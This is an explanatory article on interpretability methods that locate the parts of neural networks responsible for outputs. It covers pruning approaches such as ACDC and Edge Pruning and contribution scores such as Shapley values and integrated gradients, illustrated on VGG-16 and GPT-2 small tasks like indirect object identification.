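# Finding the parts of a neural network that produce an output: pruning and contribution scores

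## What it means to say that part of a network produced an output

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple numerical operations, governed by numbers set during training. Even a modest image classifier performs millions of these operations on a single photograph, so a full record of the operations would explain nothing to a human reader. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, therefore often look for a small part of the network that produced the output. The two main ways to find one are pruning and scoring. In pruning, researchers remove pieces of the network for as long as the output stays the same. In scoring, they leave the network whole, estimate how much each piece added to the output, and keep the highest-scoring pieces. Both methods have been applied to image classifiers and language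 models. They can pick out quite different parts of the same network because "produced the output" has more than one meaning.

### Neurons and their activations

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In many image classifiers that function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. If a neuron receives the numbers 2 and 3, with weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 0, the sum is −1 and the neuron outputs 0. A neuron's output is called its activation. Activations vary with the input, even though the weights stay fixed after training.

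VGG-16 is an image classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Given a photograph of figs, it computes one number for each class it can name, and its answer is "fig" if that class has the largest number. Many of its neurons output exactly zero along the way, partly because ReLU turns every negative sum into zero. Training also turns many neurons into detectors for a particular pattern, such as a bird's eye, and any one photograph lacks most of the patterns that the network can detect. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, take a positive activation to mean that the input has the neuron's feature and a zero to mean that it does not. They call a neuron dead when its activation is zero on the input under study, so a neuron that is dead on one photograph may be active on another.

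### Transformers and the missing name

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Its components read from this stream and add their results back to it. An attention head copies information from one position to another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small network of neurons that processes each position separately. LayerNorm rescales the stream to a standard average and spread before a component reads it, so each component's effect depends partly on what the others have added. At the end, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

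The most studied language-model behaviour in this field is indirect object identification. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the person who receives the drink. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, examined how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads, does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, but its average probability was only 49%, because words other than the two names also received probability. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which scores each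 completion as right or wrong, reports that the same model is right 79.7% of the time.

Researchers like the task because a short procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads that together carry out something like this procedure. Some heads detect the repeated name, others make the last step less likely to pick it, and a group that the paper calls name mover heads copies the remaining name to the output.

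### Naming a part of the network

To say which parts of a network produced an output, a researcher must first decide what counts as a part. A unit is any part of the network that a researcher can keep or remove. It may be a single neuron, a channel (in image networks, a group of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in the image), an attention head or a connection. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. In a transformer, edges also run between layers that are far apart, because whatever a component adds to the residual stream remains there as input to every later component. GPT-2 small therefore has few heads but about 32,000 edges, by the count in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023).

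A mask is a list that records which units of a network to keep. It has one entry per unit, 1 to keep the unit and 0 to remove it, though some methods allow values in between. The units that remain form a sub-network. Sparsity is the share of units that the mask removes, so at 90% sparsity the sub-network has a tenth of the original units.

Two more names for a sub-network depend on what it is meant to explain. In the work on image classifiers, a sub-network that explains the response to one input, such as the photograph of figs, is called a pathway. A sub-network that explains a behaviour over many inputs, such as completing all sentences of the Mary-and-John type, is called a circuit. Definitions of "circuit" differ. Wang and colleagues define it as the part of the model "responsible for some behavior". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word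 for a sparse part that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on a task. A part may meet the 2026 definition without meeting the older one.

### What it means to remove a unit

Later components take a number from every unit as input, so a researcher who removes a unit has to replace its output with another number. This substitution is called ablation, and it has three main forms.

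Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. For a ReLU neuron in VGG-16, this amounts to running the network as though the photograph lacked the pattern that the neuron detects. Setting an attention head's output to 0 has no such meaning. Later components may rely on the head's usual output as a constant, so removing it can disturb the model in ways unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

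They used mean ablation instead, which replaces a unit's activation with its average over a set of inputs. For a name mover head, they averaged over sentences built on the same template but with three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John. The average preserves the information that a name belongs here, but not which name. The weakness of this method is that the average may be a value the unit never takes. Bayat Makou and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle, where the mean is the centre and therefore not on the circle.

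Counterfactual ablation replaces a unit's activation with the one it has on another specific input. A researcher runs the model on "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", saves the output of one head, and inserts it while the model processes the sentence about Mary and John. If Mary's lead over John shrinks, the head carried something that differs between the two sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the test detects only such differences. Activation patching is the general name for copying activations from one run into another. Changing all the names lets the test detect everything that depends on them, while merely making Mary the giver and John the receiver limits it to what tracks those roles. The test misses components that do the same thing in both sentences, even if the model needs them.

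Conmy and colleagues prefer counterfactual values because they think zeros and averages take a model too far from any state it could really be in. But in their own experiments on two tiny transformers compiled to run a known program, their search recovered the right circuit perfectly with zeros and did poorly with counterfactual values. Different forms of ablation can thus yield different sub-networks for the same model and task, so any claim about a sub-network depends on the form used.

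### Enough to reproduce, or active at the time

Pruning searches for a small set of units that is enough to reproduce the output, by trying out masks and comparing the output of the remaining units with the original. Scoring estimates how much each unit contributed when the whole network ran, using the activations from that run.

An answer to the pruning question is not necessarily an answer to both. A tenth of VGG-16 may give the same response to the photograph without being the part that produced the response in the intact network, because pruning changes the inputs to the units that remain. Suppose that an active neuron has a negative weight in the sum of a neuron in the next layer, and holds that sum below zero. Removing the active neuron raises the sum, perhaps far enough to switch the next neuron on. The sub-network can then arrive at "fig" through activations that never occurred when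 the intact network processed the photograph. Khakzar and colleagues call a pathway of this kind "an artificial construct". The search does not rule out such pathways because it checks only the output.

A network may also be redundant, carrying the same information along two routes when either would be enough to produce the output. Pruning to find the smallest sufficient set of parts keeps only one route, even though both contributed to the original output.

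Which question matters depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants a smaller network that gives the same answers needs only a set of units that is sufficient to produce them. Someone who wants to know why the network classified a particular photograph as a fig needs to find the units that contributed to that output. However, those units may not be able to produce the output if the rest of the network is removed.

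### Sufficiency, necessity and faithfulness

A sub-network is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. It is necessary if ablating it, and nothing else, destroys the behaviour. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, measure both on one scale. Let F(H) be the average logit difference when only the units in H are left intact, F(M) the value for the full model, and F(∅) the value with every unit in question ablated. The score is

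(F(H) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)),

which is 1 when H does as well as the full model and 0 when it does no better than a model with nothing left. To test sufficiency, H is the sub-network. To test necessity, H is everything except the sub-network, and a score near 0 means that the behaviour has collapsed without it.

A set of components can be necessary for a behaviour but far from sufficient to produce it. Stöhr and colleagues studied how models that take both images and text decide whether one object is to the left or right of another. In Ministral3-3B, ablating 7 attention heads, 0.8% of those in its language part, left less than a tenth of the behaviour, but those 7 heads alone could not restore it. Across the models they tested, between 71% and 100% of the heads had to stay in place for the sufficiency score to rise above 0.5.

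Heimersheim and Nanda explain such cases with logic gates. Components A and B are each necessary but not sufficient if a behaviour requires both (an AND gate), and each sufficient but not necessary if either is enough (an OR gate). Real models have both arrangements. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little to it increased their contributions. Testing only whether the name movers were necessary would therefore have suggested that they were almost irrelevant.

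"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning in experiments that copy a single activation from a normal run into a run on altered input and check whether the behaviour returns. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In this circuit, a head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two. Restoring the neuron's activation is enough to bring "Prize" back. But the neuron could not have computed that activation without the head, so the neuron alone is not a sufficient sub-network in the sense defined above.

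Faithfulness is the usual word for how well a sub-network matches the full model, and it has two senses. In most experiments, it means how closely their outputs match. *MechRL* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if replacing the activity of the rest of the model barely changes the prediction, and Conmy and colleagues compare the next-token probabilities of the sub-network and the full model. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness in this sense when they report that their 26 heads reach 87% of the full model's logit difference.

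The stricter sense concerns the computation inside the network. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting algorithms. Many different procedures can sort a list, and you can't tell from the sorted list which one ran. Olah's worry is about transcoders, simplified stand-ins that researchers train to imitate a network's components. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives this worry some support. Using a toy model whose true workings are known, it shows that transcoders can replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that has the same behaviour. The toy model doesn't establish how often this happens in practice. For sub-networks, Conmy and colleagues ask the stricter question of whether a search finds the part that corresponds to the algorithm the network really runs.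 They concede that their measures of this are imperfect. One of them compares the search's results with circuits that earlier researchers worked out by hand, so it can be no more reliable than those circuits.

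## Selecting a sub-network by pruning

Engineers have pruned neural networks since the late 1980s to save memory and computing time. Interpretability researchers have adapted the technique to explain what a network does, leaving the trained weights unchanged.

### The pruning objective

Suppose that a network has n units. Let f(x) be its output on an input x, and let f(x; m) be its output when a mask m removes some of the units. The pruning objective is to

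minimise D(f(x), f(x; m)) subject to m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ ≤ k,

where D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and k is the largest number of units that the sub-network may keep. For a pathway, x is a single image. For a circuit, researchers average D over many examples of the behaviour. Many methods do not fix k in advance. They add a penalty for every unit kept, and a higher penalty gives a smaller sub-network.

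For language models, D is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full model gives each token v the probability P(v) and the sub-network gives it Q(v), the divergence is

Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v)), summed over all tokens.

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows as they become more different. If the full model gave "Mary" a probability of 1 as the next word, and the sub-network gave "Mary" and "John" one half each, the divergence would be log 2, or about 0.69.

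A researcher could instead look for the sub-network that does best at the task. Conmy and colleagues tried this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, and some of the smaller sub-networks reached a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. These sub-networks favoured the right name far more strongly than the model they were supposed to explain. KL divergence penalises a sub-network for favouring the right name either more or less strongly than the full model does.

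There are far too many masks to find the best one by trying them all. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, and a computer that tested a billion choices per second would need more than 900 billion years. For the model's 32,923 edges, the number of possible masks has more than 9,900 digits. Testing units one at a time does not work either, because the effect of removing a unit depends on which others remain. For example, if two heads form an OR gate, each looks dispensable when it alone is removed. Practical methods therefore look for a good mask, with no guarantee that it is the best one.

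### Gates for a single image

An early method for image classifiers was Distillation Guided Routing, which Wang, Su and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*. It attaches a number called a gate to each channel of the network, about 4,000 in the case of VGG-16, and multiplies the channel's output by its gate. A gate of 0 removes the channel, so this is zero ablation. Gates may not be negative, because a negative gate would reverse the sign of the channel's output, but they may rise as high as 10. For one image x, the method adjusts the gates λ to minimise

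L(f(x), f(x; λ)) + 0.05 × (the sum of all gates).

L is the cross-entropy between the full network's class probabilities and the gated network's, and it is smallest when the two match. L does not use the image's true label, so the method can also explain a wrong answer.

The second term is an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the size of each gate. It pushes every positive gate down with the same force regardless of size, so many gates end at exactly 0 instead of at small values. A channel stays in the sub-network if lowering its gate would raise the cross-entropy more than it would reduce the penalty.

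All gates start at 1, and this starting value affects which channels survive. The method then takes 30 steps of gradient descent. With the paper's settings, the penalty alone needs about 29 steps to bring a gate from 1 to 0. The method keeps the gates from the step with the lowest total loss among those where the gated network still predicts the original class. If no step preserves that prediction, it resets all gates to 1. The method needs only 30 forward and backward passes per image and does not retrain the network.

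On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the method kept an average of 13.5% of VGG-16's channels (the paper calls this share "sparsity"). The predicted class stayed the same by design. The correct class was among the five highest-ranked for 88.5% of images, compared with 90.0% for the full network. The paper's supplementary material gives similar results for two other classifiers, with 22.4% of channels kept in AlexNet and 12.0% in ResNet-50.

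Wang, Su and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones, which repeatedly removed the 2% of channels or weights with the smallest values until the predicted class changed. The simpler methods kept about 89% of VGG-16. Their method kept less of the network, but this may not be due only to better selection, since its gates can also amplify the surviving channels to make up for the missing ones, which the simpler methods cannot do. Because the gates change the strength of some channels, the resulting sub-network is not purely a part of the original network.

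The team also tested whether the selected channels were necessary. Removing the 1% of selected channels with the largest gates, about 0.13% of all channels, lowered accuracy by 34%. Removing all the selected channels brought accuracy close to zero. The team compared removing the channels with the largest gates first with removing those with the smallest first, but not with removing the same number of channels at random.

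In the higher layers, images of the same class had similar gates, so the gates alone could sort images roughly by class. Within a class, the gates grouped images by layout. Photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, fell into three groups: fish seen from the side, crouching anglers holding their catch, and unusual pictures, including a rotated one. When 400 online workers judged such groupings for 100 classes, 52% found the groups based on gates more consistent than groups based on the activations of a late layer, 22% preferred the groups based on activations, and 26% saw no difference.

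The most practical conclusion was that the gates could help detect adversarial images, which have small changes, invisible to a person, that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Wang, Su and colleagues altered photographs so that VGG-16 would assign them to a chosen wrong class. In the lower layers, the gates for an altered photograph resembled those for the original, but in the higher layers they came to resemble those for the wrong class. A simple classifier trained on the gates could therefore detect altered images. With one training image per class, it reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.905, meaning that it ranked a random real image and a random altered one in the right order 90.5% of the time. An earlier detector, based on inconsistent features, had reached 0.847. Scores were as high as 0.93 on ResNet-50 but only 0.78 on AlexNet. When the wrong class was close to the right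 one, such as "tiger cat" for a tabby cat, the gates hardly differed.

This kind of detection only requires the gates to depend on the image in a regular way, so its success does not rule out the artificial pathways that Khakzar and colleagues describe.

### Removing edges one at a time

For language models, Conmy and colleagues automated a search that researchers had until then carried out by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), masks edges and works backwards from the output. It needs a set of prompts that show the behaviour and a matching set of altered prompts that do not. It begins with the complete graph of the model, and at each component it considers the incoming edges one after another. It removes an edge by counterfactual ablation, with the value from the altered prompt. It then measures the KL divergence between the full model G and the reduced graph, and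 makes the removal permanent if

D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ,

where H is the graph that remains so far and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Otherwise it restores the edge and moves on to the next one.

In one run on indirect object identification, τ was 0.0575. If the divergence were 0.100, the algorithm would drop an edge whose removal raised it to 0.130 and keep an edge whose removal raised it to 0.170. After the first edge was dropped, 0.130 would become the new starting point. The threshold therefore limits the increase from each removal but not the total increase. The algorithm also never retests a dropped edge, and its result can depend on the order in which it visits the edges.

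ACDC has to run the model on the whole set of prompts once for every edge. The run with τ = 0.0575 took 8 minutes on one graphics processor because it used only 50 sentences and treated each head as a single unit. Conmy and colleagues usually split each head into its query, key and value inputs, which determine the positions it reads from and what it copies. These more detailed runs sometimes took several hours.

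ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already traced a circuit for this task by hand. Some of its components respond to the "17", and later ones raise the probability of larger numbers. ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-traced circuit, and they covered all five of its component types.

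That circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version, so ACDC made no false selections but found only about a quarter of the edges. The run used a task-specific measure, the total probability of the right years minus that of the wrong ones, instead of KL divergence. When Conmy and colleagues compared the selected edges with the hand-made circuit across a range of thresholds, this measure gave an AUC of only 0.46, against 0.85 for KL divergence. The lack of false selections at 68 edges is therefore partly due to the choice of threshold.

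On indirect object identification, the run described above selected nine attention heads, all among the 26 in the hand-made circuit. It missed the heads that lower the logit of the correct name. A search that maximises the logit difference did not find these heads at any threshold, because removing them improves the score. With KL divergence, the algorithm found them at a much lower threshold, but it then kept 443 edges and included many heads that the earlier work had not described.

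### Learning a mask by gradient descent

Instead of testing edges one by one, researchers can adjust all the mask values together. Gradient descent can do this only if a small change in a parameter makes a small change in the loss, but mask entries that must be zero or one can't change by a small amount. Researchers therefore use a relaxation, which lets the entries take continuous values during training and returns them to zeros and ones at the end.

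Cao, Sanh and Rush used one in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021). Their method, subnetwork probing, was meant to show whether a trained language model holds linguistic information. It masks the weights of the model, replaces removed weights with zero, and looks for a sub-network from which a simple classifier can read off the information. The relaxation is the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma had proposed in 2018. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which applies the same method, writes it out as follows. For each mask entry, the computer draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates

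S = sigmoid((log(U / (1 − U)) + θ) / β),

Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2 × S − 0.1)).

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the parameter θ, while the constant β controls how sharply S moves between its extremes. The second line stretches S to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips the result to between 0 and 1, so the mask value Z is exactly 0 when S is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when S is above 11/12. Nearly every draw removes the unit when θ is strongly negative and keeps it when θ is strongly positive. For values of θ in between, the unit is sometimes present, sometimes absent and sometimes partly present, so training can show which is better.

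The randomness also lets the method penalise the number of units kept. This count has no useful gradient because it is a whole number, but the probability that Z is above 0 equals sigmoid(θ + β log 11), which changes smoothly with θ. The method minimises the average task loss plus λ times the sum of these probabilities, then rounds each mask value to 0 or 1. Cao, Sanh and Rush kept λ at 0 for the first quarter of training, raised it steadily during the next half and then held it constant.

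Conmy and colleagues adapted subnetwork probing to circuits. They dropped the classifier, used KL divergence as the loss, masked components such as heads and MLPs instead of weights, and replaced the activations of removed components with those from an altered prompt. A mask value between 0 and 1 mixes the normal and altered activations. When they compared the results with circuits found by hand, the adapted method scored slightly below ACDC, with an AUC of 0.82 against 0.87 on indirect object identification.

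### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, combined the learned masks of subnetwork probing with the finer detail of ACDC. They gave every edge its own hard-concrete mask z. If y is the output of an earlier component on the normal prompt and ỹ its output on the altered one, a later component receives

z × y + (1 − z) × ỹ

from it. The residual stream of an ordinary transformer holds only the sum of the earlier outputs. Separate masks for each edge require the outputs to remain separate, so Bhaskar and colleagues rewrote the model to store a list of all earlier outputs and to add them up afresh for each component that reads them. This takes considerably more memory.

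Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model, plus a term that grows with the gap between the current sparsity and a target. For GPT-2 small, the target rose from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. With edge masks alone, the search tended to stop at low sparsity, so the team also added a mask for each component, which can remove all of its outgoing edges at once.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the method with ACDC and with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge without removing any. The task was indirect object identification with 30 sentence templates. They tested their circuits on 36,084 separate sentences, whereas earlier studies had used the same examples to find and test circuits. The table shows each circuit's KL divergence from the full model (lower is better) and the running time on one H100 GPU. Sparsity was about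 96.6% in every case.

| Method | 200 sentences | 400 sentences | 100,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 in 5.2 hours | 0.88 in 11.3 hours | no result |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 in 21 seconds | 3.66 in 43 seconds | 3.78 in 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 in 46 minutes | 0.22 in 49 minutes | 0.20 in 51 minutes |

At this sparsity, only Edge Pruning did better than a sub-network that picks one of the two names at random, which has a divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning's running time hardly grew with the number of sentences because the number of training steps stayed the same. At 98.8% sparsity, its circuit matched the full model as closely as ACDC's did at 96.8%, with 2.65 times fewer edges. On simpler tasks, such as indirect object identification with a single template, the methods' results were closer.

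Bhaskar and colleagues then applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2 small. The model's task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True". They looked for one circuit for prompts that contain an instruction and another for prompts that contain three solved examples instead. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 processors, or roughly 1,100 processor-hours.

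The circuit for instructions kept 1,041 of the model's 3,872,820 edges, and the circuit for examples kept 1,464. The instruction circuit answered 79.3% of the expressions correctly, against 82.0% for the full model, and the example circuit answered 87.3% correctly, against 89.3%. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about one expression in ten, which is somewhat more often than the differences in accuracy might suggest.

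The two circuits had 653 edges in common, whereas two random selections of the same sizes would share fewer than one on average. The common edges alone reached 72.5% accuracy with an instruction and 68.3% with examples. Bhaskar and colleagues inferred that the model relies largely on the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt, with some additional parts for each. They could not describe the mechanism in detail. A circuit of a thousand edges is still hard to interpret, and they explained only a small region of it, a pair of heads that may compute the value of "a and b" or "a or b".

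### Masks down to single neurons

Edge Pruning treats an MLP block as one unit, although the block contains thousands of neurons. Masking the edges between neurons would take a great deal of compute, since a single MLP block of GPT-2 small has about 2.3 million connections between its two layers. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, avoid this by masking units instead of edges. They train hard-concrete masks for whole attention and MLP blocks, for heads and for single neurons in the same run, with a separate penalty for each level. If a block's mask ends at 0, everything inside the block is removed too. Removed units take their activations from an altered prompt, and the loss is again the KL divergence from the full model.

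The method mainly saves memory, because it does not have to store each component's output separately. For GPT-2 small it needed 6.3 gigabytes, compared with 33.4 for Edge Pruning and 72.8 for edge attribution patching, so it could run on a consumer graphics card.

On the Greater-Than task, the new method kept 28 of 144 heads and removed 87.6% of the neurons in the hidden layers of the MLPs, with a KL divergence of 0.006. Edge Pruning kept 74 heads, with a divergence of 0.039. On indirect object identification, the new method kept 21 heads and Edge Pruning kept 41, but the new method had a higher divergence, 0.60 compared with 0.36. It could remove only a third of the hidden neurons. It also removed every head in layers 2 to 9 of 12, which contain several of the 26 heads in the hand-made circuit.

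The method's masks show which units remain but not which of them exchange information, so a researcher still has to work out the connections.

### Pruning models with few weights

All these circuits come from ordinary models, in which nearly every weight is nonzero and each neuron has many connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. They then pruned these models for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

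Their masks cover very small units: single neurons, single channels within attention heads, and the points at which a component reads one number from the residual stream or writes one to it. Removing a unit replaces its activation with its average over the training data. Each unit has a parameter between −1 and 1, and a step function sets the unit's mask value to 1 if the parameter is positive and 0 if it is negative. The mask therefore contains only zeros and ones throughout training, without the intermediate values that the hard concrete distribution allows.

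A step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot be used for training. Gao and colleagues use the step to compute the model's output, but replace its slope with that of a smooth sigmoid to compute the gradient. This gradient is approximate, but it indicates which way to move each parameter. They also tried hard-concrete masks but could not get better results with them.

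The loss is the error on the task plus a penalty on the number of units kept. Unlike the loss in the KL-based methods, it has no term for the difference from the full model's output. After training, the procedure searches for the number of units that gives a task loss of exactly 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. It also rescales the pruned model's logits, because these are often poorly calibrated, though Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this step is justified in general. Because the results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate and the size of the penalty, the team ran the pruning 256 times for each combination of model and task, with a program that tuned the settings along the way.

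Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. This measure somewhat favours sparse models, because every non-zero weight between two remaining units counts as an edge, and almost all the weights in an ordinary model are non-zero. Removing only the circuit from the intact sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task. The circuits were therefore necessary as well as sufficient, at least under mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues do not regard as a perfect test of faithfulness.

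The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 edges, small enough to describe completely. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark the model predicts. The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit.

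Pruning often leaves units that have almost no effect. The researchers removed these by hand to get this clean picture, which took about a day for each of the three circuits they interpreted. A larger drawback is that the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability.

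## Scoring each unit's contribution

There are several ways to score how much each unit in the intact network contributed to an output. The simplest scores need little computation, but they can be zero for units that contributed a lot.

### The effect of removing one unit

The most direct score is the ablation effect, which is the change in the output when a researcher removes one unit and leaves everything else in place. If f(x) is the output and a is the unit's activation, the score is

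f(x) − f(x; a ← 0),

where the arrow means that 0 replaces the activation. Suppose that the logit for "fig" is 12.0 and falls to 11.4 without a certain neuron. The neuron's ablation effect is then 0.6. A negative effect means that the neuron counted against "fig".

Every unit needs its own run of the network, which is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small but not for single neurons in a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts each neuron at each position in the text as a separate unit. By that count, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron units on a 1,024-token prompt.

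Researchers still define scores this way for smaller models. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) scores each of the more than 79,000 edges in Gemma 2 2B by the average change in performance when that edge alone is ablated. Sun does this separately for 64 kinds of addition problem, which differ in how many digits the two numbers have.

The ablation effect measures what a unit adds when all the others are present. Adamczewski, Li and van Gool (2024) point out in *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* that the loss from removing two units together is not the sum of the losses from removing each alone. A ranking by ablation effect does not account for this difference.

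### Activation times gradient

A gradient can estimate all the ablation effects at once. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the slope of the output as that activation changes, and a single backward pass through the network computes this slope for every unit. If a neuron's activation is 2 and the slope is 0.3, lowering the activation to 0 should reduce the output by about 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The score is

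|a × ∂f/∂a|.

Khakzar and colleagues call this score NeuronMCT, for "marginal contribution Taylor", because it keeps only the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass, however many neurons the network has. Because the score is an absolute value, a neuron with a strong effect against the predicted class ranks as high as one with an equally strong effect in its favour.

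The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same as the activation falls from a to 0. In a network built only from ReLU neurons, the estimate is exact if no later neuron switches on or off during that fall. If one does, the slope changes and the estimate can be far off.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. For a network, imagine starting with no units and adding them one at a time in some order. Each unit gets credit for the change in output when it joins, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. For unit j, the formula is

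φⱼ = Σ [|C|! (N − |C| − 1)! / N!] × [f(C ∪ {j}) − f(C)],

where N is the number of units, C runs over every set of units that leaves out j, and |C| is the number of units in C. There are N! orders in total. In |C|! (N − |C| − 1)! of them, the units that come before j are exactly those in C, so the fraction is the share of orders in which j joins that particular set. Khakzar and colleagues print the denominator as N instead of N!, but with that denominator the weights would not add up to 1.

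Adamczewski and colleagues give an example with a layer of three units. The network is right 90% of the time with all three and 10% of the time with none. Unit 1 adds 45 percentage points if it joins first, 15 or 35 if it joins second, depending on which unit is already there, and 5 if it joins last. Over the six possible orders, the average is

(45 + 45 + 15 + 35 + 5 + 5) / 6 = 25.

Unit 2 also gets 25. The three values must add up to the full difference of 80 points, so unit 3 gets 30. The ablation effect of unit 1 is only 5, because it measures unit 1's contribution only when the other two are present.

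The Shapley value is the only way to divide a network's performance among its units that satisfies the following four properties. The values add up to the difference in performance between the full network and the network with every unit removed. Two units get the same value if adding either one to any set of the other units has the same effect. A unit that never changes performance gets zero. If the measure of performance is the sum of two others, each unit's value is the sum of its values on those two.

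In *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020) show the advantage of Shapley values over gradients with a network of four ReLU units that outputs the larger of two numbers between 0 and 10. One unit is active when the first number is larger, another when the second is, and a third computes the sum of the two numbers. The fourth has an outgoing weight of 0, so it has no effect. The researchers score each unit by its effect on the network's error instead of its output. The network never makes an error, so the slope of the error is zero everywhere and activation times gradient gives all four units a score of 0. The Shapley formula gives 6.25 to each of the first two units, 37.5 to the third and 0 to the fourth. These scores add up to 50, the average squared error with every unit removed.

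The drawback is that the formula needs the network's output for every possible set of units, and the number of sets doubles with each additional unit. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 15 to 20 units. A layer with 64 channels has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, so researchers sample random orders and average over those. For a VGG-16 trained on small images, Ancona and colleagues used five samples and 100 images, which took between 4 and 22 seconds per layer on one graphics processor.

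Khakzar and colleagues define the Shapley value separately for each layer. They take the layer's activations from the intact run, set those of neurons outside the set C to zero, and compute the rest of the network. A dead neuron then always has a Shapley value of zero, because its activation is zero whether or not it is in C.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients approximate this division with far fewer runs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to score the inputs of a network, such as the pixels of an image. Khakzar and colleagues apply it to neurons under the name NeuronIntGrad. They scale the activations of a layer from zero up to their actual values and average the slope along the way. If a is the list of activations in the layer, the score of neuron j is

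cⱼ = aⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂f(αa)/∂aⱼ dα.

Raising α from 0 to 1 scales all the layer's activations from zero to their normal values. In practice, the integral is approximated by an average over a number of steps, and Khakzar and colleagues used 50. Strictly, each layer needs its own series of steps, because scaling one layer also changes the activations in the next.

The baseline, or starting point, is zero activations. Zero is an awkward baseline for pixels because it means black, and a black pixel can be part of the object in the picture. It suits ReLU neurons better because a zero activation means that the neuron's pattern is absent.

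The scores in a layer add up to the change in the output when the whole layer is set to zero:

c₁ + c₂ + … = f(x) − f(x; layer ← 0).

This property, called completeness, requires all the neurons in the layer to be scaled together. Khakzar and colleagues' formula could be read as scaling only neuron j, but the integral would then equal the effect of ablating that neuron, and the ablation effects of individual neurons need not add up to the total that completeness requires.

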